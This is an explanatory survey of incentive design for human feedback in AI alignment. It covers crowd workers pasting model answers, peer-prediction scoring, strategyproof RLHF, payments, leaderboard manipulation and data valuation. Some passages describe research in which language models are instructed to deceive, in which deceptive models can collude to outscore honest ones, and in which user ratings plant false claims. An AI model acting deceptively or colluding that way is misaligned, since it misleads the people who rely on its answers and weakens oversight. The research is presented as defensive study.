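An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk task used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the task was unusually easy to hand to a model and Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk to close permanently on 30 September 2026 (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*).

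How many contributors use a language model depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as probable users of a language model, mostly because of copying and pasting. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but that is only four fewer people than in the first group, so the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

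The best recent figure is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

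About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. In all 60 cases where the chat history showed that the study had prohibited AI, the workers got paid.

The 1% figure may be a poor guide to alignment work. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raised the estimate. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and contract work for AI companies tends to be both.

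### Why copying defeats ordinary peer prediction

Suppose one response in every preference pair is better, and the sponsor shuffles the order. People who read both responses choose the better one 80% of the time, so two of them agree on 68% of pairs. A language model's usual answer is the better response for only 70% of pairs, but each run gives that usual answer 95% of the time, so two people who paste the model's answers agree on 90.5% of pairs.

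The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule subtracts agreement on unrelated pairs, which is 50% in both cases. Two people who judge the pairs themselves therefore average 0.18 points per pair, while two who paste a language model's answers average 0.405. Raising the payment per point widens the difference in pay.

Pasting is less attractive if most others are honest. If Ben judged for himself, Ana would average 0.108 by pasting and 0.18 by judging. However, pasting takes no effort, and she may suspect that Ben is pasting too.

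### Rewarding agreement beyond the model's answer

Zhang and colleagues' solution, conditioned correlated agreement, uses the sponsor's own copy of the cheap signal. It extends correlated agreement, which gives credit for answers that tend to occur together:

1. The sponsor runs a popular language model on the items and records its labels.
2. It groups the items by the model's label. For preference pairs, one group contains those where the model chose the first response and the other those where it chose the second.
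3. Within each group, it works out which pairs of human answers count as a match. With two possible answers, this is normally just identical answers.
4. Ana gets a point if her label matches Ben's on an item they both labelled.
5. She loses a point if her label for that item matches Ben's label for a different item in the same group.
6. The sponsor averages her points within each group, then weights each group by its share of the items.

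This works like comparing weapons responses only with other weapons responses, but the sponsor groups items by the model's answer instead of by topic. If Ana pastes the model's answers, she says "first" on nearly everything in the "first" group. She therefore matches Ben about as often on unrelated items as on shared ones, and her points mostly cancel out.

In the example, the average scores are:

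| What Ana and Ben do | Ordinary score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge | 0.18 | 0.157 |
| Ana copies, Ben judges | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| Both copy | 0.405 | 0.077 |

Copying still earns something because the sponsor's run occasionally differs from the model's usual answer, and two copiers will then tend to agree with each other. If Ben copies, Ana does better by copying too, so copying remains an equilibrium. Before counting effort, they each earn less when both copy than when both judge. If judging costs 25 cents per pair, the sponsor has to pay at least $1.84 per point to keep Ana honest when Ben is, and at least $3.14 for both to be better off judging than copying.

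### When the score favours honesty

Let Z be the sponsor's model label. If two contributors report honestly, their average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(Z=k)\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|P(i,j \mid Z=k) - P(i \mid Z=k)\,P(j \mid Z=k)\Bigr|$$

where i and j are the two contributors' answers. This is the formula for correlated agreement, applied within each group of items and then averaged.

Zhang and colleagues give a stronger and a weaker condition for the score to work. The stronger condition is that once the sponsor knows Z, a pasted answer reveals almost nothing more about the right answer, and two pasted answers are related only through Z and the right answer. If the other contributors are honest, no strategy can then beat honesty by more than a small margin, even one that combines a contributor's own judgement with the model's, such as answering "unsafe" if either judgement is "unsafe".

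The weaker condition requires only that, given Z, two honest answers share more information than two pasted answers do, and more than a pasted answer shares with an honest one. The condition holds in the example, where 0.157 is larger than both 0.077 and 0.021. It protects against contributors who judge some items and guess or paste answers for the rest, as long as their own judgement of an item doesn't affect which they do.

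Zhang and colleagues consider more complicated strategies unrealistic, since a contributor who has already judged the item has little reason to cheat. But many people ask the model first and overrule it when its answer looks wrong. This combines the model's answer with their own judgment, so the weaker condition doesn't cover it.

They checked the conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 preference pairs rated on a five-point scale. They generated three sets of labels with each of five language models. Two sets represented contributors who paste a model's answers, and the third represented the sponsor's own labels.

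The stronger condition failed because pasted answers remained related to each other and to human answers. The weaker condition held when the sponsor used the same model as the contributor who pasted, except for GPT-4 on the preference pairs. There, the dependence between two GPT-4 runs was still 0.256 after accounting for a third, compared with 0.225 for two people, by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which omits the ½ in the formula. If everyone had pasted from GPT-4, they would have scored higher than honest contributors.

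### Tests with simulated cheaters

The researchers then replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% submitted a language model's labels, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of items. The researchers assumed the remaining labellers were honest.

They measured how well each score separated cheaters from honest labellers by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen honest labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. On the preference pairs, the averages were:

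| Model the cheaters used | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximisation | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Expectation-maximisation here estimates the right answers and each labeller's error rates together. It did at least as well as the conditioned score except against GPT-4, probably because labels from the weaker models looked like ordinary bad work. Another method, which counted agreement only where it differed from the sponsor's model, also reached just 0.70 against GPT-4.

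The conditioned score was also more reliable. Against GPT-4, its 10th-percentile AUC across trials was 0.77, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the other methods. On the social media comments, it beat correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 against GPT-4.

The best result comes from the one case where the weaker condition failed. This was possible because at most a fifth of the simulated labellers used GPT-4, so most of their peers were people. The test supports using the score to find a minority of cheaters, but gives little evidence about what would happen if most contributors pasted in model answers. No one was paid based on the score.

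Even as a detector, the score is imperfect. Some of the original labellers scored below the average cheater, though some of these may have cheated too and others may have had difficult items. A sponsor also has to guess which model contributors use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest, which worked well in simulations where cheaters chose between two models.

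### If models learn to answer like people

All five models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other four were weaker or much smaller. Newer models could defeat the method by matching either the typical human answer or the variation between people.

Suppose the model's usual answer in the example is the better response 100% of the time instead of 70%. The sponsor's label then accounts for most of the agreement between people, so two honest contributors average only 0.034. Ana could earn 0.051 by pasting while Ben judged, and two people who pasted would earn 0.077. The weaker condition fails once the model's usual answer is right on more than about 92% of pairs.

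Alternatively, suppose each run of the model behaves like a different person and independently chooses the better response 80% of the time. Pasted labels would then have the same statistical pattern as human ones, and contributors would average 0.115 whether they judged the responses themselves or pasted the model's answers. No score based only on labels could distinguish pasted labels from human ones. The data might be just as useful, but the sponsor would be paying for labels it could generate itself.

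Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people, any agreement left among people after accounting for the model's answer may reflect shared mistakes, which the score would reward.

### Using peer prediction to train language models

Peer prediction can also score language models that answer questions themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, wanted a way to evaluate and train models that are too capable for anyone to supervise reliably. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, tries to predict one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read scores

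$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

Here the source is the model being scored, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers that probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target.

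For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions with known answers but hid those answers from the scoring method. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They then applied DPO to 120,000 pairs, preferring high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

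This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can supply a useful training signal. However, three of the four copies were not instructed to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority.

Small experts often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model did better as a direct judge, with a correlation of 0.24. But the pattern was uneven. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest version of a model outscored its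 deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions.

The theory says that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all the models share the same background beliefs. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The number required by the proof is

$$m, n \geq \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

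where n is the number of participants, m is the number of experts, I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how much beliefs differ, ε is the most a participant could gain by lying, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, this comes to roughly 80,000 participants and 80,000 experts, even when ε is as large as I₀ + L₀. The experiments used a handful of each. Smaller groups may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

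The theorem also does not rule out collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half of a group of four. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models mostly still scored higher. Models trained on similar data could also make the same mistakes without colluding, as people do when they paste answers from the same model.

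The method worked better in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and better on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but only 0.02 across humanities topics and −0.56 for general knowledge. All the questions had checkable answers, so these results don't show how well the method would work on matters of taste.

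### Banning assistance or paying for what people add

A ban on AI assistance works only if contributors expect the sponsor to enforce it. Suppose pasting in a model's answers saves Ana 25 cents on each of 1,000 labels a week, and dismissal would cost her $5,000 in future work. Honesty is in her financial interest only if she faces at least a 5% chance of getting caught each week. An unenforced ban may mainly deter people who would have been honest anyway.

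Since a few workers account for most of the language model assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. A sponsor could do this with conditioned scores and investigate workers whose scores stay low.

The alternative is to allow assistance and pay for what people add to it. Prolific's *LLM use in research a study into mitigation strategies* argues that model use isn't always cheating and may sometimes improve the work. The sponsor could show every contributor the label from its own model and use that label to calculate the conditioned score. Copying the label would earn zero, and the stronger condition would hold as long as contributors didn't consult other models. But honest contributors would also earn nothing on easy pairs where everyone agrees with the model, so the sponsor would need to add a flat payment for each item.

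The better policy depends on what the sponsor wants to learn. AI help can improve labels for factual questions, as it did when Jain and colleagues gave raters search results and quotations. For questions of taste, the sponsor wants the contributor's own reaction, which could change if the contributor sees the model's answer first. A ban makes more sense for these questions, though it is harder to enforce on a single click than on a written answer.

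## Contributors who want to steer the model

Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their political views or their company's products has a reason to lie other than saving effort. They may read every response carefully, so checks for carelessness won't catch them, and the payments in the previous sections may be too small to persuade them to be honest.

Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule at $4 per point, an honest label in the safety example earns 26 cents on average, and a reversed one loses 26 cents. Reversing 50 labels on a favourite topic therefore costs a contributor about $26. A company could easily value a more favourable model at $100,000, and the sponsor would have to pay everyone nearly 4,000 times as much per point to outweigh that.

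A single contributor usually has little effect on a large dataset, which limits the temptation to lie. But 50 labels can matter a lot if the dataset has only 200 pairs on a topic. The sponsor can change how it combines the labels, instead of paying more, so that lying no longer gets contributors what they want.

### Averages and medians

Three people have to agree on a single setting, such as how cautious a model should be. They want 2, 4 and 9, and each prefers results closer to their own number. If all three report honestly and the sponsor averages their numbers, the result is 5. The third person can get 9 by reporting 21 instead, since (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9.

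Limiting reports to between 0 and 10 reduces the exaggeration but doesn't end it. The three would settle on reports of 0, 2 and 10, because none of them could then do better by changing only their own report. The average is 4, which is a reasonable compromise, but all three reports are false.

If the sponsor uses the median, or middle report, the result is 4 when everyone is honest. The third person can't raise it by reporting a larger number, and reporting a number below 4 would only move it further from 9. The first person can't lower it either, and the second already has what they want, so the median is strategyproof. But the median doesn't depend on how far away the other reports are, so it would still be 4 if the third person wanted 900.

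### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The median works because the options lie on a line and someone who wants 9 will never prefer 2 to 4. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers cases where people may rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always chooses one particular voter's favourite. In an ordinary election, for example, a voter whose favourite can't win may do better by voting for their second choice. A majority vote between two options avoids this problem.

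*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to RLHF by turning any election into a training problem, with possible model behaviours as the candidates and contributors as the voters. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one contributor or choose between two fixed behaviours. Methods that use chance can only mix rules of these two kinds.

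With ten contributors, one behaviour might be worth 1 to the first contributor and almost nothing to the rest, while another is worth almost 1 to the first and 1 to each of the others. A method that follows the first contributor's preference gets a total value of about 1 instead of nearly 10. A method that chooses between two fixed behaviours can do just as badly, because everyone may dislike both.

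In general, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy when there are k contributors. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since the loss occurs even when the sponsor knows everyone's reported preferences perfectly. But this is a worst case, and if most contributors agree, following one of them does little harm.

### How much damage one contributor can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that existing methods are not strategyproof. In one, the first contributor cares only about one feature of a response, say accuracy, and the second only about another, say friendliness. A balanced style scores 0.5 on both, while a blunt style scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both contributors are honest, the balanced style wins with a total of 1 against 0.75, and the first contributor gets 0.5. If the first contributor pretends to dislike friendliness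 as much as they like accuracy, the balanced style's total falls to 0.5, so the blunt style wins and the first contributor gets 0.75.

A contributor who lies can harm everyone else far more than they benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one contributor fakes a strong preference about something nobody cares about, which destroys almost all of the model's value and brings the contributor a negligible benefit.

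This extreme result requires a method that lets one person's reported preference outweigh everyone else's combined. Contributors only choose between two responses, but the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently they choose. The estimated score gap would be 0.4 for someone who picks the friendlier response 60% of the time and 2.9 for someone who picks it 95% of the time.

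### The pessimistic median algorithm

To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that each contributor's score for a response is a weighted sum of features the sponsor can measure. They also assume that a model can have any combination of these features within fixed limits, so that making it more cautious doesn't force it to be less friendly. Their algorithm then has four steps:

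1. The sponsor estimates each contributor's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. It works out a range of weights around each estimate that very probably includes the true ones.
3. For each feature, it finds the medians that are possible given those ranges.
4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the sponsor knew the weights exactly, honesty would always be a contributor's best choice. The best policy would push each feature to its upper limit if the median weight were positive and to its lower limit if it were negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating a preference doesn't add votes and hiding it can only help the other side.

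In practice, estimation errors can change the outcome of a vote, so contributors may still gain a little by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain for contributor i is no more than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per contributor, and κᵢ is lower when the contributor's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours well. Collecting four times as many labels from each person halves this limit.

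The algorithm's shortfall from the best policy has a limit too. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* depends on how well the labels cover the best policy. Going from 100 to 400 contributors halves the first term, but each of them would have to supply 16 times as many labels to keep the second from growing.

The first term also relies on the median preference being close to the average one. Suppose 60% of contributors mildly want less of some feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% strongly want more, with a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so more of the feature would be better overall, but the median is −1, so the algorithm provides less. Adding more contributors with the same split of opinion won't fix this.

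Nor are real features always independent. A model that refuses more dangerous requests will probably refuse more harmless ones too.

### Treating each question as a vote

Ordinary RLHF may be less open to manipulation when contributors always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that the trained model then has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question by picking a contributor at random and following their choice. If 70% prefer response A to response B, the model in effect chooses A 70% of the time. A contributor who prefers A would only lower that share by lying.

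This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because fully decisive labels contain no information about the strength of a preference, so contributors have nothing to exaggerate. But real contributors often waver. Someone who would honestly choose A 60% of the time can raise A's share by choosing it every time. The result also assumes that users' questions resemble those in training and that the model doesn't simply give the highest-scoring response.

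When contributors have the same influence on every question, the rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which picks one contributor by lottery and does what they want. Contributors can safely report honestly because their reports matter only if they win. But the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, since a small group with very strong preferences may lose out to a majority that barely cares.

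Wojtowicz and colleagues found no conflicts this severe in four datasets of human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible benefit, but some of the 2,387 people in the language model data would have been worse off under it than under a model that chose at random. As with the sushi rankings, nobody made these choices under the rule being tested.

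### Charging groups for their influence

A provider could also charge contributors for their effect on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider organisations that share a fine-tuned model, such as hospitals in one city. Each organisation submits a reward model describing its preferences and states how many people it represents. The provider then trains the model to maximise the total value to all the organisations, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

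Without charges, groups usually gain by exaggerating. For instance, a group that places some value on every possible response can get a better model by understating the value of the one it likes least. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard method from auction theory, in which

$$\text{charge} = \text{others' value without this group} - \text{others' value with it}$$

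Consider two candidate models and three groups, ignoring the training penalty. The values are in thousands of dollars:

| Group | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 16 |

If everyone is honest, the provider chooses Y. Group A pays nothing because B and C would have chosen Y anyway, so it nets $7,000. If A claims X is worth $20,000, the provider chooses X. B and C then get $3,000 instead of $9,000, so A pays $6,000 and nets $4,000.

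Under these charges, honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others do, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. If the provider's estimate of each person's value for any response is off by at most ε, a group of w people may gain by misreporting its preferences, but by no more than 2wε.

The main drawback is the extra training. To calculate each group's charge, the provider has to train a model without that group, so ten groups require ten additional runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no additional runs but gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative charges that the provider has to pay out.

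The researchers tested the charges using Llama-2 7B, an older language model, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could get a better model by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group, but the charge rose enough to make honesty the most profitable choice in every case. The researchers tried only these two kinds of lie. To save computation, they chose from a set of blended models instead of training a new one each time.

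### Giving accurate contributors more weight

A sponsor can also reward contributors with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose collecting labels in rounds, perhaps weekly. Contributors state the probability that one response is better than another, and the sponsor trains on a weighted average of their answers. Later, it finds out which responses customers preferred and updates each contributor's weight:

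$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1-\alpha \times \text{average of }(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\right)$$

The outcome is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and α sets how harshly the sponsor penalises errors. This is the quadratic scoring rule again, but contributors earn weight instead of money.

Hao and Duan recommend an α of about 0.2 for 100 contributors over 100 rounds. Suppose α is 0.2 and Ana always thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. After 20 rounds, her weight will be 46% higher on average if she reports 70% each time than if she exaggerates to 100%.

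Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the weighted average becomes about as accurate as the best individual contributor, while the average error of a plain average or a median can stay higher indefinitely. They assume that each contributor wants the sponsor to select their own report, and find that this can give contributors a reason to misreport under the median. In the 2, 4 and 9 example, people only wanted the result to be close to what they preferred. Hao and Duan checked their method in simulations with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

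The weakness is the assumption that contributors want as much weight as possible for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about how the model behaves. Someone could build up weight by answering honestly for months, then use it to steer the model on the one topic they care about.

The method also rewards predicting what customers like. A contributor who knows that most customers disagree with them does best by hiding their own opinion. That may suit a company with a commercial product, but not a sponsor that wants to know what contributors themselves value.

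### Which methods work with unpaid users

A sponsor can't realistically charge people who rate a chatbot's answers for free. It could deduct the charge from a fixed fee for paid contributors, since the fee wouldn't depend on what they reported. But an additional training run for each person would cost far too much.

Medians, random dictatorships and reweighting work without payments. But the pessimistic median algorithm and reweighting need many labels from the same person, and a casual visitor may supply only a few. A random dictatorship, which follows randomly chosen contributors, is more practical because it needs only one label from each. Cai and Li's filter for unpaid users doesn't solve the problem, because it is designed to detect inattentive people and a manipulator may be very attentive.

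### Public rankings and the Borda count

The stakes can be large on voting sites. In October 2026, investors valued Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, at $3.1 billion, nearly double its valuation ten months earlier, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena sells performance analysis based on users' feedback. A high ranking on its site can bring publicity and customers to a model's developer.

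In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated manipulation using more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models from the site, then called LMArena. They studied dishonest voting, selective choice of prompts, and adding extra models to the ranking. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and combining the last two raised one by 45. Under 2% of the votes was enough to raise many models by two or three places. Models just below a cluster of similarly rated rivals were easier to move, while those already near the top were generally harder.

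These were simulations on past data, not attacks on the live site, and the results for dishonest votes assume manipulators can tell which models they are judging. Larger rankings should also be harder to manipulate, because the number of manipulated votes required grew roughly in proportion to the total. On Arena's main text ranking, 2% of the more than 5 million votes would be about 100,000. But size may offer less protection than this suggests, since Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank in a simulation based on 1.7 million votes.

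Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. When every pair of candidates is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to pooled votes put the candidates in the same order as the Borda count.

Under this rule, a candidate with no chance of winning can change the result. If three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, but without C, A would have beaten B by 3 points to 2.

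Preference datasets can have the same problem, since reward models also fit Bradley-Terry scores to pooled choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that choose any candidate who beats every other one head to head. In the example, these rules would choose A. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to them too, so they can reduce manipulation but not rule it out.

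For rankings, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by models that already do well. This follows a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second ½ and the third ⅓. With this weighting, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8 in their simulations, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Sites could also stop developers from submitting many similar models at once.

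One proposal for limiting dishonest voting is to verify accounts and look for voters whose choices consistently help one model. These voters are harder to detect when a group divides the manipulation among its members or when someone manipulates only some of their votes. To counter selective prompts, a site could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. That would keep a large number of prompts on one subject from dominating the ranking, but each vote in a small group would count for more.

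*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's chatbot ratings could plant false claims in a model trained on user feedback. A sponsor could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account, but this only helps if it can stop people from opening several accounts.

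## Paying for how much the data improve the model

A sponsor could pay contributors for how much their data improve the trained model instead of judging individual labels. The improvement comes from everyone's data together, so the sponsor needs a rule for dividing the credit. Under the most popular rule, a contributor can earn more by submitting the same labels from several accounts, even though the copies give the model no new information.

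### The Shapley value

Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a batch of labels. Training on either batch alone makes the model worth $12,000 more to the sponsor. The two batches contain the same information, so training on both adds the same $12,000.

An obvious way to value a person's contribution is leave-one-out, which measures how much value the model would lose without their data. Here the model would lose nothing if only Ana's or only Ben's data were removed, so neither would earn anything for a $12,000 improvement.

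The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a contributor's average marginal addition over all the orders in which contributors could join. If Ana joins first, she adds $12,000 and Ben adds nothing. If Ben joins first, it is the other way round. Each of them therefore gets $6,000. For n contributors, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

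where N is the set of all contributors and v(S) is the value of training on the data from group S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before contributor i.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets these four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to the value of the whole pool.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
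- *Null player*: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the sponsor adds together two measures of value, such as helpfulness and safety, each payment is the sum of the payments under the two measures.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to machine learning in *Data Shapley* (2019). There, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, usually measured on a validation set of examples kept out of training. A "contributor" can be a single labelled example or a whole dataset.

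Leave-one-out breaks the efficiency condition because its payments can total less or more than the data are worth. It pays Ana and Ben too little because their data are interchangeable. If their batches were instead useless separately but worth $12,000 together, it would pay each of them $12,000, for a total of $24,000.

### The cost of retraining

Computing the formula exactly means training a model for every possible group of contributors. Nine contributors can form 511 groups, and 20 can form more than a million.

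The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders of the contributors. For each order, the sponsor adds one contributor's data at a time and retrains the model after each addition. The sponsor then averages how much each person's data improved the model across the orders. With nine contributors, 20 orders take at most 180 training runs. Halving the random error takes about four times as many orders.

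Another option is to value the data with a simpler model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example based on the most similar examples in its training data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) explains that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for this kind of model. But data that help a nearest-neighbour classifier may not help a language model.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out value of an example without retraining, by calculating whether a small training step on that example would also reduce the model's error on the validation set. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts them to DPO.

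### Valuing preference data

Little of this research concerns alignment data, and most of the work that does is meant to find useful or faulty labels, not to pay contributors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures how individual labels affect a reward model. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) modifies DPO to limit the influence of labels that differ greatly from the rest, and uses this to detect bad ones. No published experiment seems to have paid people according to the measured value of their preference labels.

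The work closest to a payment rule is by Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They reduce the number of training runs from one per group to one per source. The sponsor trains a separate model on each source, always starting from the same base model, and records how much this changes the log-probability of each response. To predict a model trained on several sources, it adds up the changes:

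$$\text{score}_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here π₀ is the base model and πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone. Suppose the base model favours one response over another by 0.2 on the log scale. If training on one source raises this gap by 0.5 and training on another lowers it by 0.3, the predicted gap for both sources together is 0.4.

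The formula is exact if the developer trains on one source after another and every stage of training reaches its ideal solution. Real training doesn't reach that solution, so Tamine and colleagues compared the predictions with actual models, using four base models and groups of three, six and nine sources. The errors were at most twice the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

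They then valued nine sources from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with nine training runs instead of 511. They used each group of sources to choose from a fixed list of responses to each prompt, and scored the choices with each of three reward models. Sources with high values under one reward model tended to have high values under the others, although ShareGPT and UltraChat stood out under only one. Most of the sources derived from a collection called FLAN had values close to zero.

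These results make it practical to compare a handful of large sources. They don't yet show how to pay thousands of individual labellers, because measuring each labeller's contribution would take a separate training run. The comparison also used models trained on one source after another, whereas a sponsor would normally mix the sources together.

### Copies under a second name

Copying data costs almost nothing, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Markets*. Suppose Ana opens a second account and submits the same batch again. Three accounts now have interchangeable data, and whichever comes first in the order adds the full $12,000. Each account gets $4,000, so Ana's income rises from $6,000 to $8,000 and Ben's falls to $4,000. With ten accounts, Ana would get about $10,900.

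In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove that this is a general problem. They assume that data have diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Under the Shapley value, submitting copies from extra accounts then never reduces a contributor's total payment. As the number of copies grows, the payment rises towards what the data would be worth if nobody else had contributed, because extra accounts make it more likely that one of them comes early in the order, when data are worth the most.

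The Banzhaf value avoids this by averaging a contributor's marginal addition over all groups of other contributors, giving each group the same weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

When Ana has two accounts, each adds something only to groups that don't include the other. That rules out half the groups, so each account earns half of what Ana's single account did. With three accounts, each earns a quarter, so Ana earns less in total than she did with one.

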